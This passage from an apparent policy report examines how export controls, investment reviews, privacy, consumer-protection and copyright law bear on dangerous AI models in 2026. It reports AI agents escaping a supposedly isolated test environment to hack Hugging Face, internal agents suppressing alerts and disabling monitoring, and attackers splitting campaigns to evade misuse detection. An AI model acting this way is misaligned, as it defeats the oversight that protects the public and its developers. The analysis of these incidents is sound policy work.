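The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

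- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the model stays on a server and the user receives only its answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler now heads, advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

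The government could reply that a foreign developer needs only access to a model to distill it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't apply that reasoning to ordinary software. A company that gives a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program has not exported it, even though a skilled engineer could work out much of the source code from it.

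In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the authority plausible for some purposes. He argued that a model's parameters best fit the legal definition of technology, but that ordinary users never receive them. A control on parameters would mainly keep foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the weakness, away from the models. Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and listed no forbidden kinds of answer.

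Another problem with the second legal ground is that it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order applied equally to Canadians, Koreans and Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one.

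No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government can therefore try the same thing again, and the next developer will have no precedent to rely on.

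### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The other commitments concern future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell officials about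 serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them computing power for research.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
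- how easily others can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion. A government using such a scale would have had a reason to ask for a fix without withdrawing the model from everyone. But the scale comes from the companies whose models it would be used to judge, and it was still a draft when Anthropic announced it in June.

### GPT-5.6 and the threat behind a voluntary scheme

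On 26 June, the day the department partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with the government and planned a wider release within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the full release for 9 July.

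The order to Anthropic made the request to OpenAI harder to refuse. The executive order of 2 June had asked developers to show new models to the government voluntarily. A congressman asked Kessler how he would get the next laboratory to take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

Two people told CNBC that by mid-July officials were also deciding which organisations could use new frontier models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". In October the government had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covers, among other things,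 according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

A voluntary scheme backed by a credible threat may do more for safety than the order did. The threat gives developers a strong reason to let officials test a model before release, when a serious weakness is still easy to fix. But it only improves safety if officials use it against dangerous models, and nobody outside the government knows what they count as dangerous. A company may therefore conclude that staying on good terms with the White House will protect it better than strong safeguards would.

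### What the order did for safety, and what it cost

The shutdown itself probably achieved little. For 19 days attackers could not use Fable 5, but they could use weaker models that found the same flaws. Defenders lost more, because Mythos 5's approved partners went two weeks without a tool for repairing their own software. In terms of the leader-and-follower model, the order did not delay the dangerous capability, because Anthropic had already trained the AI model and still had it.

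James Lewis of the think tank CEPA calls the ban irrelevant to the real problem, which is that commercial software is full of flaws and the United States has no mandatory standards for fixing them. He argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to America's, and China says it has programs that find flaws as well as Mythos does. He concludes that the order's main effect was to show foreign customers that the United States is an unreliable supplier, and he predicts that they will turn to Chinese models.

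Lewis is persuasive about software standards, which would help against every attacker, whichever model they used. But he goes too far when he calls the danger from AI imaginary and says there are no real-world examples, since unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, as Mills reported. A hostile state's existing skills are also a poor guide to what criminals could do if a model cheaply gave them the same skills.

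The loss of foreign trust could raise the risk if customers move to open-weight models, which nobody can recall or monitor. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three early signs of this. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted a model free of "the risk of export controls". But training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Showing displacement would require figures on customers who switched.

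Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of the engineers at American laboratories, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the problem, because the regulations do not count foreign-born citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons. On 26 June the department also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction, but for two weeks the order had kept some of the company's researchers away from the model they were trying to make safer.

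Using these powers may also lead companies to report fewer weaknesses. Amazon told Anthropic about a problem, as a responsible tester should, and within days the government had taken away a product in which Amazon had invested billions of dollars. Employees joked that their company had "snitched". Another company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may therefore decide not to tell officials.

On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said he could extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). The delay is more than twice as long as the government's shutdown, and it comes before the public has the model. The June order may have made Anthropic more cautious,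 but so may the incidents with its own unreleased models.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the June order arrived. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The label, which the government had never before applied to an American business, barred contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon.

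Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

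The concern behind the ruling is reasonable. An army cannot depend on a tool that its supplier might change or switch off during an operation, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces work. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without declaring Anthropic a risk. The designation makes it more expensive for any developer to refuse a dangerous use, and handing weapons to AI systems without human control is one way a malfunction could kill many people.

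The two actions also contradict each other. In the supply-chain case, the government treated a developer's control over its models as a danger. In June, it demanded that the same developer use that control to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models were officially too dangerous both for the government's own use and for foreigners. The Pentagon's designation also did not keep the models out of government. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks.

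### Investment reviews

Governments can also use national security powers to control who owns or funds AI companies. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of federal agencies, examines foreign purchases of American businesses and some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology. The president can block a deal or undo one that has closed, so a hostile state cannot simply buy an American laboratory and its models. It can still steal the parameters, hire the staff or copy the models through distillation. The committee also has no authority over a dangerous model that an American company builds with American money.

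The US Treasury's outbound rule, in force since January 2025, works in the other direction. It restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, because the investors bring contacts and expertise as well as money. As issued, the rule sets these thresholds for the computing operations used in training:

| Chinese company's AI system | What American investors must do |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | Notify the Treasury |
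| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequence data | Stay out |
| More than 10²⁵, on any data | Stay out |

The rule also bars investment in systems meant only for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, whatever their size. The government wrote it to keep American money from strengthening China's armed forces. Yet its lower threshold for models trained on biological data suits catastrophic risk better than the single threshold in California's safety law, which misses small specialised models.

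In the leader-and-follower model, the outbound rule can at most delay the follower, and only if other investors do not replace the Americans. The Center for AI Safety notes that in June 2026 DeepSeek was on course to raise $7.4 billion in its first funding round. China has many investors of its own, so the rule may affect who owns DeepSeek more than what it can build. The rule matters most for start-ups that need a foreign backer's advice and connections.

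China also controls deals. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would review whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Such a review can keep a skilled team from joining a foreign rival. But this review would have little effect on whether a dangerous model exists, because Manus built its agents on other companies' models.

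### China's security assessment

China requires an official check before release, which the American states rejected. Every AI service for the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. More than 700 generative AI models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and products must display their filing numbers. The regulator can fine or suspend a company that breaks the rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this system as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

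China's assessment of generative AI services can only reduce catastrophic risk if it tests for catastrophic abilities, and it mostly tests what a chatbot says. A technical standard for the assessment, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), lists 31 risks, including content that threatens the state or "socialist core values", discrimination, stolen business secrets and violations of personal rights. Developers must check samples of training data and answers, and show that the model refuses questions it should not answer. Nothing on the list requires them to measure how well a model can break into a computer network or evade human control.

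DeepSeek's R1 was available to the public under China's filing system, yet it complied with nearly all the malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test. The system also did not require Chinese laboratories to publish the results of any tests of whether their models could help with weapons.

The rules also cover only services offered to the public in China. A company that develops a model for its own use does not need to file it, and filing a chatbot does not stop people abroad from downloading its parameters. But China has an agency that routinely examines models before release and has the staff and legal power to do so. If the Chinese government became concerned about catastrophic abilities, it could add tests for them to this process, while the US government would first have to pass a law or interpret an existing one more broadly.

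### Compared with safety laws

National security powers and safety laws have almost opposite strengths.

| Power | How fast can it stop a public model? | What evidence must officials show? | Appeal | Can developers predict it? | Reach into internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Within hours | None in public | Difficult, and untested for AI models | No, there is no published standard | Only foreign staff |
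| US review of foreign purchases | It can only stop a deal, usually after 45 days or more | A confidential national security case | Very limited | Partly, the timetable is public | None, unless a deal comes with conditions |
| China's assessment | Before release | The developer must show that it passes | No independent court | Mostly, though political demands change | None |
| State safety laws | They cannot | A violation, proved in court | Ordinary courts | Yes, the statute lists the duties | Plans and risk summaries |
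| EU AI Act | Only after release | The Commission must justify its demand | EU courts | Mostly | Little |

The letter's great advantage is speed. If somebody found a universal jailbreak for a model that could attack power grids, waiting for a court or the next quarterly risk summary would be absurd. But officials can also act on weak evidence and never have to defend it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency. The models were still offline and their developer was still guessing when the four members of Congress wrote to ask who would decide when to restore access and by what criteria.

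A statute could let officials act quickly but require them to produce evidence soon afterwards. For example, it might let them suspend a model for a few days, require them to give the developer their technical findings, and have a judge or an expert panel decide whether the suspension continues. In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety, but would also override local laws on AI development.

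Export controls are also hard to enforce on AI models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that officials normally check exports by serial numbers and site visits, neither of which works for a cloud service. Users can disguise their location, and the June order did not stop an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner. The order worked because Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. A less cooperative company could have blocked foreign internet addresses, kept its American customers and left any remaining compliance questions to lawyers.

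If showing a model to a foreign employee counts as an export, officials could use the letter to restrict even a model that its developer uses only internally and has never released. But they could only remove the foreign staff, so the model would keep running with fewer people watching it.

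## Do privacy and consumer protection laws reach dangerous systems?

Privacy law has changed what AI companies tell their users and when they launch products in Europe, but it has hardly affected how they train their models. It can also make AI less safe, because a developer that deletes its customers' data cannot search it later for signs of misuse. Consumer protection and public nuisance law may have more effect. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents carried out during testing, and the court could order OpenAI to change how it develops models.

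### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person and binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

An AI developer needs a lawful basis for training on personal data, even data from public web pages. Developers cannot ask everyone named on the internet for consent, so they often rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, a developer must have a lawful purpose that it could not reasonably achieve with less personal data, and people's rights must not outweigh that purpose.

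People can also ask a company to erase their data. That is easy in a database, but a trained model stores what it has learned about a person across billions of parameters, so there is no single entry to delete. Developers can filter the model's answers, but this hides the information without removing it.

National data protection regulators in Europe can order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that they could also order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data if milder measures would not work. California, New York and Illinois give their officials no comparable power over a dangerous model. But European regulators could order erasure only if the developer had mishandled personal data, however dangerous the model was.

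The fines are large too. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum at 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater, slightly more than under the EU AI Act.

### Italy's two orders

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages.

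In April the Garante set its conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, choose a valid legal basis for training, let people object, and ask users their age. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. By then it had published a fuller privacy notice, added an age check and created a form for opting out of training. It offered to erase false information but said correcting it was not yet technically possible.

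None of these conditions concerned what ChatGPT could do. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, two weeks before the order and did not have to retrain it.

The Garante's order against DeepSeek achieved less. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

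But DeepSeek had published the parameters of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone in Italy could still download R1 and run it without sending data to China. Running it this way protected users' privacy, but it did not make R1 less likely to comply with malicious requests.

### Late launches and a looser law

Large companies have also delayed launches in the EU because of privacy law. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy. In June 2024, at the same regulator's request, Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and it did not start until May 2025. It released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 during the pause. Without the posts, those models may have been worse at European languages, but Meta still built them.

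When a product launches late in Europe, Europeans have less time with it and European criminals have slightly less convenient access. The delay does not change when the developer first has the capability.

The EU is now relaxing these rules through the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the bloc's digital laws. The AI part, which postpones some deadlines in the EU AI Act, took effect in July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The data part is still under negotiation. On 21 October the member states agreed on a version that would amend the GDPR to state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems. Many developers already do this, but whether it is legal is disputed. The member states also kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating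 stance*.

The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps still disagreed widely in early October, and that Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. The three institutions then have to agree on a text.

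People who care mainly about catastrophic risk have little reason to campaign for or against this change. It would reduce the legal risk of training in Europe, but developers have trained frontier models under the present rules without much difficulty.

### What the GDPR did to ordinary companies

The best causal evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who obtained usage records for 2015 to 2021 from one of the world's largest cloud providers. Their sample contains 37,304 companies, just under half of them in Europe. They compared European companies with American ones in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud services before the GDPR. The two groups followed similar trends until 2018, so the law is a reasonable explanation for the later difference.

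Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 25.7 percent less data and used 15.4 percent less computing than the trend among American companies would predict. The law does not restrict computing, but companies with less data to process need less of it. Demirer and colleagues found that companies cannot easily make up for missing data with more computing.

If privacy law cut frontier developers' computing by 15 percent, it would be a significant brake on AI. Several features of the study make that unlikely:

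- It leaves out multinationals, which can move data and computing to another country. All the leading American developers are multinationals.
- Larger companies and those that use computing most intensively had smaller cost increases. The GDPR raised the cost of data by 22.4 percent on average, but data made up only 23 percent of what companies spent on data and computing together. Total production costs rose by about 0.6 percent for software companies and 0.1 percent for manufacturers.
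- The main comparison ends in March 2020, before chatbots, and the records do not show what the companies used their data for.

Storing the training data is also a trivial expense for a frontier developer, and costs far less than the chips that process it. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes of text, which fits on a few large hard drives.

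The study's figures probably fit a small European AI company better than a large American one. If so, the GDPR slightly favours the large American companies over their European competitors. Those American companies build the most capable models, so this would not delay any new capability.

Personal data also rarely makes a model dangerous. A model learns to attack computer networks from code and reports on software flaws, and it learns virology from scientific papers. Removing information about private individuals from the training data would leave nearly all of this material in place. The GDPR protects people's genetic data, but it does not cover virus genomes. Personal details help attackers write convincing phishing emails, a common first step in cyberattacks, but an AI agent with internet access can look up those details when it needs them.

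### Deleting data or looking for misuse

Privacy can conflict with safety once a model is in use. Many businesses pay for "zero data retention", under which the developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them. Automatic filters can still check each request, but nobody can look for patterns across several days.

Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. An attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, or divide a hacking campaign into many harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives this as the reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, which requires the company to keep all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable later models for 30 days. The rule changed nothing for consumers,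 because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but businesses with zero data retention had to accept the 30-day period to use the new models.

Under protections Anthropic added, its employees can read a conversation only if its systems flag potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. It automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the data is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

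Customers still objected. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that Microsoft told its employees not to use the model, and that Anthropic could keep flagged prompts for up to two years. In August OpenAI used the issue to set itself apart. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it kept its promise of zero retention and previewed a system for spotting misuse across several interactions. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

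Anthropic partly gave way in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 companies, that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans the logs for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. The system entered public beta in late November (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Until it was ready, eligible customers could again use Fable 5 with zero retention. For almost three months, then, Anthropic exempted those customers from the monitoring it had called necessary in June.

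The new system should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank is the victim and wants to know. It works less well if the attacker is the customer or the employee who reads the warnings. An attacker who spreads a campaign across accounts at several companies may also be harder to spot when each company holds its own logs. However, large banks and hospitals are unlikely attackers, and a customer that would otherwise have insisted on zero retention now has at least some monitoring.

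No data protection authority appears to have published a view on Anthropic's 30-day rule, but the GDPR could permit it. A company may not keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but network and information security counts as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary. A fixed limit, automatic deletion and restricted access all help to meet that test. Keeping everything a filter flags for two years would be harder to defend, because filters often flag harmless requests.

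The pressure on Anthropic came mainly from customers, especially banks, law firms and others with confidentiality duties. A regulator could publish guidance that settles how long developers may keep logs to detect catastrophic misuse, and who may read them. Without guidance, developers have a commercial reason to compete by monitoring less.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an Axios report in which a person familiar with the probe said that each demand is more than 50 pages long and also covers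 marketing materials and details of safeguards.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives as part of an expanding investigation into AI safety (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC's ban covers both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. This lets the FTC punish a developer that claims to have safeguards it lacks, but a developer can avoid trouble by promising less. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Carelessness with a dangerous model could meet that definition even if the developer had promised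 nothing.

The FTC has made companies destroy AI models. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC acted because of how the company had treated people's data, which is also the basis for the European power to erase models.

The FTC would find it harder to write an order to make models safer. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to contain AI agents adequately would have the same problem, since even the developers are still working out how to do that.

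### The states against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it already had age-appropriate protections and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

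These accusations are serious, but they concern harm to individual users. If the states win, the likely results are age checks, clearer warnings and better handling of users in distress. A company could make all these changes without making its model any worse at breaking into networks.

California's suit of 16 November, by contrast, concerns an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

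Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He argues that this endangers critical infrastructure and makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, and that the company's safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

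OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

#### Could a court change how OpenAI builds models?

A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. States have sued polluters and drug companies for creating one. Public nuisance law fits the Hugging Face attack better than SB 53 does, because it requires no deaths or injuries and lets a judge order a company to remove the danger.

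Such an order could apply inside the laboratory, before any release. It might require OpenAI to cut test environments off from the internet, have outsiders monitor its agents, or stop an experiment when monitoring fails. These measures would directly reduce the risk of losing control, but they would slow OpenAI down a little and would not bind its competitors. Pusateri's complaint that other laboratories have the same problem is therefore a good argument for a general rule, but it does little to excuse OpenAI.

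Bonta first has to win, and that could take years. In California's best-known nuisance case, Santa Clara County sued companies in 2000 for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. At that pace, a ruling on the agents of 2026 would come too late to be useful. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the danger is pressing, and a settlement would be quicker still. OpenAI might accept new testing rules to end a damaging case, and other developers might then adopt the same rules to avoid being sued.

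The suit could also make developers less open. Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI has published. In early October the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers now have a reason to keep such findings to themselves. A court could weaken that incentive by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour, and legislators could do more by requiring disclosure, so that staying silent would also carry a legal risk.

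## Does copyright law slow the most capable models?

Copyright law has barely slowed the most capable models, though it has made AI developers pay for some of the books they took and has changed how they get new ones. The largest settlement so far, $1.5 billion, is about 0.2 percent of what the biggest American cloud companies are expected to spend on AI in 2026. A ruling that training itself is illegal would cost developers far more, but the first two American judges to rule on chatbots both sided with the developers on training. Even a strict copyright regime would do little about dangerous capabilities, because it would remove text from the training data based on who owns it, regardless of how dangerous it is.

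### When is copying for training legal?

To train a model, a developer copies each text into a collection, then into a cleaned version, and then into the strings of numbers that the model processes. Copying a text normally requires the copyright owner's permission, so the dispute is about whether training falls under an exception.

In the United States, that exception is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. Judges decide case by case, so a ruling in favor of one developer does not protect others.

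A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Its Recital 106 extends this to every developer that sells in the EU, wherever it trains its models. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, points out that this conflicts with the US government's position that training is fair use. A recital explains a law but does not bind anyone by itself, so Recital 106's force outside Europe is uncertain.

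### What the courts have decided

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, and later bought and scanned millions of print books. Three authors sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). The court's *Order on Fair Use* (June 2025) held that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026.

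Two days after the Bartz order, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He found Meta's training "highly transformative" even though the books came from pirate sites, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. But he thought authors could win a similar case by proving "market dilution", in which a model floods the market with books that compete with theirs but don't copy them. The thirteen authors suing Meta had not argued this properly. The Bartz judge rejected the theory altogether, according to Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs is*. In June 2026 the Kadrey authors asked permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Their remaining claim is that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

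The copyright owner won *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. In February 2025, ABA Journal reports, a judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 summaries and that this was not fair use because Ross was building a direct competitor. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court agreed, in the first appeal ruling on AI training (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026)). Ross's product did not generate text, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. But lawyers expect copyright owners to use the ruling's reasoning against chatbots, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

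Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. It held that storing the lyrics in the parameters was copying, and that the exception for data mining did not cover it. The ruling was open to appeal. In *Getty v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London decided that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the main copyright point.

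The largest case is still undecided. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the Times and other publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. In early November 2026, they were waiting for a New York judge to decide whether he could settle the main questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What copyright costs

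The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and owners have claimed 91 percent of them (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Damages for 482,000 books could therefore have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion.

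The settlement was a serious expense for Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's piracy could make its copyright battle existential*, the company had raised just under $15 billion in 2025 and expected to spend $3 billion more than it earned that year. The settlement equalled a tenth of the money raised and half of the expected shortfall. Transformer also notes that days after the judge sent the case towards trial, Anthropic's chief executive told staff the company would accept money from Gulf states. It had turned down Saudi money the year before. Anthropic was growing fast and had other reasons to want capital, but a large legal bill could push a cautious developer towards investors it would otherwise refuse.

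The settlement looks small next to current spending. The table compares it, and several possible awards to the publishers suing OpenAI, with Graylin and Rosenwasser's figure of $725 billion for American cloud companies' spending in 2026 and Scott Alexander's figure of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6.

| Payment | Total | Share of $725 billion | Share of GPT-6's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
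| Bartz settlement | $1.5 billion | 0.2% | 2–6% |
| 10.8 million works at $750 | $8.1 billion | 1.1% | 11–32% |
| 10.8 million works at $3,000 | $32.4 billion | 4.5% | 43–130% |
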